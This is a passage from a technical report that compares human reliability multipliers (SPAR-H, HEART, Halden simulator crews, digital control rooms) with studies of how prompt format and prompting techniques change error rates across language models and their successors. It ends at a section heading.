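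Agreement between methods can be misleading when they share sources. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Framework to Collect Human Reliability Analysis Data for Nuclear Power Plants* that SPAR-H, an earlier American method called ASEP and the Korean standard method all rest on THERP's data. Those data date from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, come mostly from outside the nuclear industry and include many expert judgements. SPAR-H also borrowed from HEART when it revised crew dynamics, so agreement between the two on that factor is not independent evidence.

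### Multiplication as a convention

Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight developers and researchers of human reliability methods for *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, the NRC's review of how the factors combine. The interviewees generally called multiplying the factors together a historical convention and had no strong mathematical justification for it. All but one thought that the factors influence one another, although most methods treat them as independent. Several preferred to use the methods qualitatively and saw the numbers as a requirement of the wider risk assessment.

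In the experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed, results were mixed when people worked under two stressors at once, such as heat and noise, but the combined harm was generally about the sum of the separate harms. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method also adds most of its factors. It sums the amounts by which the multipliers exceed 1, then adds 1 to the total. In the SPAR-H example of high stress (2) and poor procedures (5), this gives a factor of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 instead of the 10 that multiplication gives.

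The choice between adding and multiplying effects determines whether a multiplier carries over from one condition to another, even for the same person. If the effects add, poor procedures multiply a calm operator's error rate by 5 but a stressed operator's by only 3, because they raise the stressed operator's overall factor from 2 to 6. A multiplier measured in a calm test session would then be too high for the same operator in an emergency. Adding effects can also produce error probabilities above 1. When Baweja and colleagues simulated the IDHEAS-ECA formula, this happened in between about 1% and nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of failure. They recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time, because existing studies mostly cover one or two.

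### New measurements on simulators

Liu and Li (2014), in *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR-H*, measured how task complexity, available time, time pressure and experience affected error rates in a microworld, a simplified simulation of a control task. People made more errors than SPAR-H predicted under the various combinations of these factors. The relative effects of experience and stress agreed with SPAR-H to some extent. The effect of complexity depended on how much time and experience people had, so no single multiplier for complexity would have fitted every combination of time and experience.

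A larger test took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. As the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes, 14 crews of licensed operators went through two kinds of nuclear accident, each in a standard version and a complicated one. In one accident, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the complicated version added a break in a steam line and the loss of radiation readings. In the other, the plant lost its feedwater, and the complicated version added a weak pump and two water-level gauges that stuck at a reassuring value. A later paper on the same experiment, *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), gives the number of crews that failed to meet the criteria for each task:

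| Task | Failures, standard version | Failures, complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The extra faults in the tube rupture multiplied failures to isolate the steam generator by 7 and failures to lower the pressure by 2, and had no visible harmful effect on cooling. These numbers are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 50 for the multiplier of 7. According to the NRC's summary, all 14 crews isolated the steam generator in the standard version. If that is correct, the multiplier for isolation is undefined because there were no failures to multiply.

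One effect was large enough to be clear even with only 14 crews. Near the end of the complicated tube rupture, a relief valve stayed partly open. Seven crews had an indicator that showed it as closed, and none of them ordered the backup valve shut within five minutes. The other seven had an indicator that showed it as open, and all of them gave the order in time.

Thirteen teams of analysts had predicted the failure rates without seeing the results. Even without the highest and lowest predictions for each task, their predictions differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the tube rupture and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. The methods ranked the tasks in different orders, and many teams underestimated the failure rate on the hardest ones. They overestimated it in another case, where many teams had assumed that one failure makes the next more likely. All seven crews that started emergency cooling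 too late in the complicated version still started it within 25 minutes of the steam generators running dry. The multipliers explain only part of these errors, because the teams also had to decide which conditions applied and how strongly.

The effect of a condition can also depend on who does the task. Park and colleagues' 2022 experiment had 20 licensed operators from Korean plants and 20 nuclear engineering students run a simplified reactor simulator. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, report the same data together with results from a more complex simulator, for a total of 36 operators and 36 students. Their counts give these error rates per task step:

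| Simulator | Students | Operators | Students' rate divided by operators' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 78 of 8,307 (0.94%) | 54 of 8,368 (0.65%) | 1.5 |
| More complex | 86 of 9,048 (0.95%) | 28 of 9,360 (0.30%) | 3.2 |

Inexperience thus multiplied errors by about twice as much on the more complex simulator. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two multipliers is 1.3 to 3.8. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats errors by the same person as independent. The accidents and procedures also differed between the simulators. For comparison, low experience in SPAR-H multiplies errors by 3 for actions and by 10 for diagnosis.

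Automation also seems to have affected students and operators differently. In some start-up exercises on the simplified simulator, participants controlled the reactor's rods or feedwater by hand, and in others an automatic function did. Students' error rates were 4.1 times as high on the automated steps as on the manual ones. For operators the factor was 1.7, which was not statistically significant at the 10% level. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic function raised the power, although the procedure required them to keep the temperature below 399°C. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect operators from this lapse. They did not test whether the difference between 4.1 and 1.7 was statistically significant, so it is only suggestive.

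Baseline error rates differed even more between the simplified simulator and the full-scale ones that operators train on. Park and colleagues (2022) reported that the largest difference for a single type of task was about sixtyfold, for continuous manual control, such as cooling the reactor with bypass valves. Students performed the wrong action in 22 of 44 attempts on the simplified simulator, and operators did so in 9 of 556 on the full-scale ones, but these raw counts give a difference of about thirtyfold. Operators' most common type of error also changed. On the full-scale simulators, they left out 131 steps and did 58 wrongly, while on the simplified one they left out 16 and did 38 wrongly.

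### Digital control rooms

Newer nuclear plants have digital control rooms, with screens and computerised procedures instead of panels of dials and switches. In training sessions on full-scale simulators, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute recorded how often licensed crews failed to correct their errors. Crews in analogue control rooms failed to correct 11 of 17 errors in gathering information (65%), compared with 12 of 27 (44%) for crews in digital ones. For errors in carrying out actions, the failure rate was higher in digital control rooms, at 67 of 77 (87%) compared with 11 of 20 (55%) in analogue ones.

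Park and colleagues (2024) think that large shared displays and personal workstations make information easier to find, while the extra work of navigating between screens makes wrong actions harder to correct. The improvement in gathering information is based on so few errors that it could easily be due to chance, but the decline in carrying out actions probably isn't. The analogue and digital simulators also represented different reactor designs, so the screens may not explain the whole difference.

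Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling (2020), in *Effects of digitalization of nuclear power plant control rooms on human reliability*, reviewed the wider literature and could not conclude that either kind of control room is always better. A few effects seemed universal, but most depended on the design. The main categories of performance-shaping factor, such as training and procedures, still seemed relevant in digital control rooms, although their effects on error rates may differ. An analyst could therefore keep the same factors but might need new multipliers for them.

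Direct comparisons tend to be small or to measure something other than errors. *Analog, Digital, or Enhanced Human-System Interfaces* compares three versions of a turbine control system using a single crew of three. In *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, 46 participants followed instructions on paper or on a screen, and those using paper were slightly more aware of the situation.

### The case for human stability

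People share a biology that does not change from year to year, so a night-shift worker in 2026 has the same kind of body clock as one in 1985. Bell and Williams drew on laboratory experiments, field studies and accident records for the time-of-day multiplier they added to HEART. Most studies find that reliability falls in proportion to the sleep lost, by about 20% for every 24 hours. The effect of age is also fairly uniform between 25 and 85, and Bell and Williams cite a study of air traffic controllers in which long experience gave little general protection against it. An analyst therefore has good reason to expect these conditions to make the next group of workers less reliable too.

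An analyst can measure how much people differ from one another. The Halden crews handled the same accidents in very different ways, and testing 14 of them gives a rough idea of the spread as well as the average. A plant also replaces its staff gradually, and the operators it hires next year will have much the same training and range of abilities as the current ones. By contrast, an analyst who runs one AI model repeatedly learns nothing about its successor. Testing many models, as Roig did, shows how much existing models differ, but a developer can train the next one in a way that puts it outside that range and then move every customer to it on the same day.

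This argument is strongest for the sign of effects that come from the body, and it doesn't guarantee that their published size is right. The HEART review raised the multiplier for lost sleep only from 1.1 to 1.2, but it raised the one for age from 1.02 to 1.16 per decade. If the age multiplier compounds, a 60-year age difference now means 2.4 times as many errors, compared with 1.13 times under the old figure. None of these studies repeated the same experiment on people several decades apart, so the claim that human responses have stayed constant is a reasonable inference from biology.

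Shared biology gives much less reason to expect stable multipliers for conditions that depend on equipment and training. The effect of inexperience differed between two simulators, automation seems to have hurt students more than operators, and digital control rooms changed which errors crews corrected. These conditions are also the closest human counterparts of prompt format and tool access, whereas a language model has no equivalent of lost sleep. Human multipliers are therefore a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear, because the most stable ones concern conditions that don't apply to AI models.

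By March 2018 the NRC had completed three baseline experiments at its human performance test facility. It then planned to test whether the findings would generalise by bringing in formerly licensed operators and using both an analogue and a digital simulator.

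## Prompt formats tested on many models at once

Prompt format is convenient for checking whether condition effects carry over between AI models, because researchers can change it without changing the task. They write each question in several formats that keep its meaning, run every version on several models, and compare how the formats rank by error rate on each model. If two models share a ranking, an analyst who knows the worst format for one can avoid it on the other without a new test.

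Researchers can also use the same data to check whether the models keep their order when the format changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) ranks the models under each prompt and averages the correlations between those rankings. Models can keep the same order across formats even if they differ in which format suits them best. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time in one format and 80% in another, while model B is right 60% and 70% of the time. A is ahead in both formats, but A does better in the first format and B does better in the second.

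### Punctuation and document styles, 2023 and 2024

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, generated prompt formats with a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a prompt from parts. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules vary the capitalisation, the separators, the spacing and the numbering of answer options, but not the wording. They tested ten random formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The *spread*, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats, had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

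They also checked, for pairs of formats, whether the format that did worse on one model also did worse on another. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

| Models compared | Format pairs in the same order | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 57.5% | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B | 55.9% | 0.12 |
| Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version | 61.1% | 0.22 |

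The paper is known for this weak correlation. Noise probably explains part of the disagreement, but agreement was low even between Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version, which is the same model with extra post-training.

Breaking a format into its parts doesn't make its effect on accuracy easier to predict. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps in about a third of the chains, the share expected if the formats were in random order. The effect of a format change can also depend on how researchers score the answers. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when researchers scored the answer option the model rated most probable, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when they scored the text the model wrote.

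He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, compared whole document styles. They used plain text, Markdown (which marks headings with # signs and emphasis with asterisks), and JSON and YAML, two ways of writing structured data. The content stayed the same. Their panel had two versions of GPT-3.5, which differ in how much text they accept, and two of GPT-4. The table gives the best and worst format for each model:

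| Test | GPT-3.5, both versions | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | JSON / Markdown | Markdown / JSON | Markdown / JSON |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | JSON / plain | plain / JSON | Markdown / plain |
| Names in financial text | plain / YAML | YAML / plain | YAML / plain |
| Translating Java to C# | JSON / plain | Markdown / plain | Markdown / plain |
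| Translating C# to Java | JSON / plain | JSON / plain | JSON / plain |
| Translating code (HumanEval-X) | YAML / plain | JSON / plain | JSON / plain |
| Reconstructing functions (FIND) | plain / Markdown | plain / Markdown | Markdown / plain |

The two GPT-3.5 versions had the same best format on all seven tests, and the two GPT-4 versions had the same best format on five. Between generations, the best format matched on only one or two tests. He et al. measure this overlap by listing each model's best formats, including statistical ties, and dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was above 0.7 within GPT-3.5 and often below 0.2 between generations. Because there were only four formats, an overlap below 0.2 on a single test must be zero, meaning the two models shared no best format.

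On HumanEval, switching from plain text to JSON cut GPT-3.5's error rate from 59.8% to 40.2%, a multiplier of 0.67. Applying that multiplier to the June version of GPT-4, which had an error rate of 23.8% in plain text, would predict 16% in JSON. The observed rate was 78%, a multiplier of 3.3. On the November version, error rates across the four formats differed by less than four percentage points. He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust to format, but the largest gap in their results is for a GPT-4 model.

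Plain text was the worst format for all four models on all three code-translation tests. For C# to Java, using plain text instead of JSON multiplied errors by 1.4 for GPT-3.5, 1.3 for the June version of GPT-4 and 1.9 for the November version. The direction of this effect was stable, and its size varied moderately.

### A factorial experiment on essay marking

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tested newer models and varied the content of the prompt as well as its form. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities, which human examiners had already marked. Three features of the prompt varied:

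- *Rubric detail*: no marking criteria, a short description of each grade band, or the full rubric for the assignment.
- *Calibration*: no information about typical marks, the share of essays that usually get a given grade, or that share plus a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle.
- *Scoring strategy*: give a mark directly; judge substance, evidence and clarity separately before combining them; or choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, and then settle on a mark.

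A design that includes every combination of settings is called a *factorial*. This one has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts, which makes 81 combinations of prompt and model. For each combination, Corsi and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between the model's mark and the examiner's on a 100-point scale. They then calculated, for each model, how much of the variation among its 27 error figures came from each feature. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

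| Feature | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | 57% (29–78%) | not significant | not significant |
| Calibration | not significant | not significant | 24% (3–48%) |
| Scoring strategy | not significant | 35% (8–60%) | 32% (6–56%) |

The most important feature for Gemini had no significant effect on the other two models. However, the intervals are wide because there are only 27 figures per model. Corsi and colleagues report no test of the interaction between feature and model, so the differences between models are only suggestive. Rubric detail is the feature most likely to have a different effect across models, since even the lower end of Gemini's interval is 29%.

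These percentages are shares of different totals. In a separate analysis of individual essays, the prompt accounted for 2.0% of the variation in Gemini's results, 1.2% in Claude's and 0.4% in GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, scoring strategy therefore explains a third of a small amount of variation. The shares also don't show which strategy works best for each model, so GPT-5.4 and Claude could both respond to scoring strategy and still do best with different ones.

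At the first university, the best combination was Gemini with the full rubric, the warning about bunched marks and direct marking. Its error was 5.8 marks, and it put 74% of the essays in the right grade band. The worst was Claude with direct marking and neither a rubric nor calibration, which had an error of 10.9 marks and put 48% in the right band. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0 marks, which is smaller than the worst combination's error.

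The gap between best and worst was 3.8 to 5.1 marks across the three universities. Corsi and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits because they picked the extremes after seeing the results on the same 153 essays, so some of the extremes will be partly due to luck. They have kept another 611 essays for a later test. Each gap also compares two different models, so it mixes the effect of the prompt with the difference between the models.

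The results also varied by university. At the second university, the worst combination was Gemini with the full rubric, the grade shares and direct marking. The best prompt at the first university was the same except that it included the warning. An analyst reusing an estimate of a prompt's effect would therefore have to match the marking conventions as well as the model.

### Reversals between vendors and within them

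Prompts with much smaller differences can also rank differently across models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares 58 similar ways of asking a model to rate the quality of 2,780 journal articles, measuring how well each prompt's scores agree with an expert's. Across the 15 pairs of models, the correlation between how well the prompts worked on one model and on the other ranged from −0.68 (Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 mini) to 0.52 (Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1), with an average of 0.14. Adding that the score should be based on the title and abstract was associated with poor results on Gemma 3 and the best results on GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 may agree most because DeepSeek made the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 by training a Qwen model further.

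*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with a far easier task, checking whether an item belongs to a short list. All seven models were fairly accurate overall, but many prompt wordings gave perfect results on only one or two.

The sign of an effect can even differ within one vendor's range. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's condition, and presents the same 527 cases as formal questions and as conversations. These are some of the error rates:

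| Model | Formal question | Conversation | Multiplier for conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.7% | 27.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 25.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.0% | 30.0% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.0% | 32.3% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 22.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.2% | 22.0% | 0.8 |

The reversal between Opus and Haiku is unlikely to be due to chance. The conversational format raised Opus's error rate by 12.6 points (confidence interval 8.5 to 16.5) and lowered Haiku's by 7.0 (2.1 to 11.9). Applying Opus's multiplier to Haiku would give a predicted error rate of 69% in conversation, more than twice the true figure.

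For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models in July 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest large models in any of the panels, and no panel includes GPT-6 Astra. In one experiment, the models wrote a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, presented as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text on any model. With 40 rules, the share that Gemini followed was 18 percentage points lower with prose than with plain text, while the other models' results differed by less than one point. Many of Gemini's failed outputs contained no essay, only what looked like the end of an internal check of the rules.

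Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message. With 160 rules, the share of rules followed rose 6.6 points on Haiku and 5.1 on the larger Qwen model. It fell 8.7 points on Gemini and 1.8 on the smaller Qwen model. The move had no clear effect on Sonnet 5.

Adding rules, by contrast, made full compliance less common in all five models. With 10 rules, between 59% and 94% of essays satisfied every rule, but with 80 rules almost none did. Each extra rule is another chance to fail, so adding rules should hurt any model that sometimes breaks one.

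In a second experiment, models answered questions about facts in a fictional reference work. Format made almost no difference up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82% from Markdown. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 answered 87% correctly from plain text and 67% from Markdown. The error rate with plain text was therefore 3.4 times the rate with Markdown for Haiku and 0.4 times for Sonnet 5, although at different lengths. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, asked three times. Three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers from Markdown were replies that the information was insufficient, so the format may have affected how often it tried to answer more than how well it could find the fact.

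### Predictors of overall sensitivity

A model's overall sensitivity to format is easier to predict than which format works best for it. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with public weights, using five templates that differ in details such as capital letters and separators. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones from the same series, and nearly all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models. Including solved examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity.

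Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, were more sensitive to format than dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. The difference remained when Qin and colleagues compared models with similar numbers of active parameters. They suspect that a small change in format can send the same question to different experts.

Their measure of sensitivity splits the model's preference for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words and records how much these contributions change with the template, so it is not an error rate. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. Models that scored as more sensitive also gave less consistent answers, but a model can change many answers without making more mistakes overall.

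Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, measured accuracy directly, with formats and tasks modelled on those of Sclar and colleagues. On ten tasks they found:

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |

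GPT-4.1 had a smaller spread than Qwen 2.5 7B but was hardly more accurate, so fewer mistakes alone don't explain the smaller spread. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, yet its spread was about a quarter that of the two small dense models, which suggests that size or training can outweigh architecture. On individual tasks, the spread for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 could still reach 8 to 10 points.

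Large models could still be sensitive to prompt format in 2023. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 17 points across 320 formats on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 6 points on GPT-3.5, though they scored the two models' answers differently.

The main evidence against the trend comes from models that process images. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) ran 61 prompts on ten such models and found GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro more sensitive than the eight open models. However, some of the prompts change the meaning of the request. One tells the model to act as a careless student, which should cause more mistakes in a model that follows instructions well. The result may therefore reflect instruction following more than sensitivity to layout.

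Some models from 2025 and 2026 are almost unaffected by the prompts researchers have tried. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on law-school admission questions with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format, and found no significant differences. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's results were equivalent across prompts within a margin of two percentage points. But both models were about 98% accurate, so their error rates could double from 2% to 4% and stay within that margin. A small spread in accuracy this close to 100% is therefore weak evidence of a stable multiplier.

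Newer frontier models seem less sensitive to prompt format on average, but an analyst can't assume that the effect is small on every task. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 misjudged 46% of 154 contract clauses with a standard prompt that included solved examples, and 7% without the examples.

Training on varied formats may explain the decline, but experiments have had mixed results. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on the same examples in different formats. Accuracy rose, but the spread shrank significantly on only one model. Sadrieh (2026) had more success in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* with a method that resolves conflicts between the model updates that different wordings would produce. On fully fine-tuned models, the method nearly halved the variation in results on individual examples.

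### Smaller effects without a stable ranking

A fall in sensitivity to format is not evidence that the ranking of formats is stable. Suppose an old model's error rate is 10% with Markdown and 30% with JSON, and its successor's is 8% with Markdown and 6% with JSON. The spread has fallen from 20 points to 2, but the ranking has reversed. Qin et al. and Seleznyov et al. compare how much different models' results vary, not whether the same formats do best on them. The studies that compare rankings mostly find weak agreement, including on models from 2025 and 2026.

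When prompt formats have similar error rates, their ranking may not matter. The analyst doesn't need to know which format is best if all of them keep errors below the operator's limit. But where the differences still matter, the formats become harder to rank as the differences shrink.

*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which has models calculate flows in an electrical grid, shows that a ranking of formats can be uncertain even for one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with one format on the first 50 cases and with another on 100 new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct value in 37% or 38% of the same 100 cases, depending on the format.

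A format's effect can vary between questions even when its average is reliable. On the four models Sadrieh studied, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. A single wording was rarely the best or worst for every example, so a format's multiplier also depends on the mix of questions.

Averaging scores across prompts is one way to avoid relying on a ranking of prompts. On five of the six models in the study of 58 prompts for rating journal articles, the average score across all the prompts agreed with the expert better than any single prompt did. Part of the gain comes from combining 58 answers instead of using one. But on Gemma 3, averaging ten answers to different prompts usually beat averaging ten answers to the same prompt.

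### Time and vendor differences

Testing a panel of models once can't show how an effect changes when a developer replaces one of them. Corsi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, and *AcuityBench* includes Opus 4.7, but the tasks and prompts differ too much for a before-and-after comparison. The two GPT-4 versions that He and colleagues tested allow a closer comparison because the prompts and tests were the same, but they are only one pair and also differ in speed and input limit.

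*dQwen3.5* (September 2026) includes results for small diffusion language models at two stages of training. These models refine a passage in several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. Replacing a coding test's own markers with ordinary code formatting raised one model's score by 1.2 points after 50 billion tokens of training and by 6.2 points after 100 billion. On a larger model, the gain fell from 5.0 to 1.2 points. The gains changed much less on a stricter version of the test, so the larger shifts may be mostly noise.

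Panels with only one model per vendor also can't show why vendors differ. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 differ in size, training data, post-training and chat template, and any of these could explain why rubric detail mattered more for Gemini. One model can't represent its vendor either, since Claude Opus and Claude Haiku showed opposite effects in *AcuityBench*. To isolate a cause, researchers need models that differ in one respect, such as Falcon 7B with and without instruction tuning.

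An analyst can test whether an effect survives an update by running the same prompts on the new model while the old one is still available. Repeating the experiment by Corsi and colleagues would mean marking 153 essays with each of 27 prompts, or 4,131 marks for each new model.

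## Prompting techniques compared between a model and its successor

Running the same experiment on a model and its successor is the most direct test of whether a condition effect persists after an update. The two models come from the same developer, unlike those in a mixed panel, and the successor is the one the analyst will have to use.

Most such comparisons concern prompting techniques, which are instructions or examples that a user adds to a question to try to get a better answer. *Few-shot prompting* puts a few solved examples before the real task. In *step-by-step prompting*, also called chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A multiplier below 1 means that the technique reduced errors.

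### Requirements of a fair comparison

Both models need to be tested on the same tasks, preferably ones published after both finished training, because the newer model may have seen more of the answers to older tasks. The models should also belong to the same size class, or the analyst can't separate the effect of better training from that of extra parameters. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, define the system under test as the saved weights, chat template, sampling method, output limit and answer-extraction program. Only the weights and the chat template that comes with them should differ between a model and its successor.

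The benefit of a prompting technique can depend on the output limit. On 60 maths questions, Zhang and Zhang asked Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, a small Microsoft model, to reason concisely instead of at length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the number of correct answers rose from 37 to 45. With 4,096 tokens, three answers improved and three got worse. In two repeats, the concise prompt helped at both limits, by 18 and 23 percentage points at 2,048 tokens and by 12 and 8 at 4,096. Part of the benefit apparently came from finishing before the limit.

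Even an identical token limit can make a comparison unfair if the successor writes more. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, switched on the built-in reasoning of two Alibaba models of similar size and allowed each up to 30,720 tokens per answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the limit on 0.1% of questions and answered 96.2% correctly. The later Qwen3.5-35B-A3B hit the limit on 42.2% of questions and answered 55.3% correctly. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would conclude that reasoning had lost most of its value in the newer model.

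The program that reads the answers can also create or hide an effect. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested a technique in which the model invents and solves three similar questions before the real one. Accuracy was 53% when the program read the last answer in the output and 22.5% when it read the first. If a successor arranges its output differently, its measured accuracy could change for the same reason, even if its answers are no better or worse.

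### Three pairs of models on coding tasks

The broadest successor comparison is by Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. They paired GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4o, Qwen2 7B with Qwen2.5 7B, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Large. Each model wrote Python functions taken from open-source projects, and the projects' tests decided whether a function was correct. The baseline prompt, known as zero-shot, contained only the task and a request for one block of code. The other four prompts added something:

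- *Few-shot*: two examples of inputs and outputs.
- *Step-by-step*: an instruction to think carefully and explain the answer step by step.
- *Contrastive*: the step-by-step instruction, two correct worked examples and two wrong ones, which the researchers made by shuffling names and numbers in a correct explanation.
- *Reasoning in code*: the step-by-step instruction plus a request to express every step as code.

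Every model answered every prompt three times, which produced 19,620 answers. Rudyk and colleagues started with 218 tasks and dropped the 23 that had at least one answer with no usable code, leaving 195.

They report the change in the number of functions that passed. Few-shot prompting raised it by 10.2% on GPT-3.5-Turbo but by only 2.8% on GPT-4o. It lowered it by 5.5% on Qwen2 and raised it by 2.4% on Qwen2.5. Step-by-step prompting raised it by 10.0% on Mistral-7B and lowered it by 3.8% on Mistral-Large. Their pass counts, averaged over the three runs, give these multipliers on failures:

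| Technique | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Step-by-step | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Contrastive | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning in code | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The effects look smaller on this scale because the models failed more than half of the tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed an average of 113.3 tasks with the baseline prompt and 105 with examples, a ratio of 0.93. GPT-4o failed an average of 112.3 and 110, a ratio of 0.98. Examples therefore reduced failures by about eight tasks on the older model and two on the newer one, so the reported decline in their benefit is a difference of six tasks out of 195.

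Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the four sets of answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's multiplier divided by GPT-3.5-Turbo's would run from 0.83 to 1.35. Even the largest change in the table, for step-by-step prompting in the Mistral pair, has an interval that includes 1, or no change. A paired analysis could narrow these intervals, but Rudyk and colleagues report only descriptive statistics. The three runs add little precision because they repeat the same tasks.

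The change from a loss on Qwen2 to a gain on Qwen2.5 is the least certain. Few-shot prompting lowered Qwen2's score by three to six tasks in every run. It raised Qwen2.5's score by five tasks in the first run and one in the second, then lowered it by one in the third. Qwen2.5's baseline score alone varied between 69 and 75 tasks.

Khojah and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a 2025 study, which Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated with the same model. On the same 195 tasks, the few-shot multiplier for GPT-4o was 0.93 in the original study and 0.98 in the repeat. These two multipliers differ as much as those for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o do. The baseline pass rate also differed, at 47.7% in the original and 42.3% in the repeat. The cause is unknown but could be a different snapshot or different serving software.

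Only the Qwen pair clearly meets the size requirement, and even those two models ran on different providers' services. Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters, so its response to step-by-step prompting may reflect its size more than its age. The two Mistral models also received their prompts in different markup. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its models, and it released GPT-4 between the two tested. Dropping the 23 tasks may also have hidden some harm, if a technique made a model exceed the output limit or write no code. All six models date from before 2025, and none reasons at length by default.

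All three newer models did best with contrastive prompting, followed by few-shot, step-by-step and reasoning in code. None of the older models had exactly this order, though GPT-3.5-Turbo came close. The newer models' rankings are therefore more similar to one another than to those of their predecessors. Some of the margins are tiny, however, such as the third of a task between contrastive and few-shot prompting on Mistral-Large.

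### Step-by-step prompting on models that already reason

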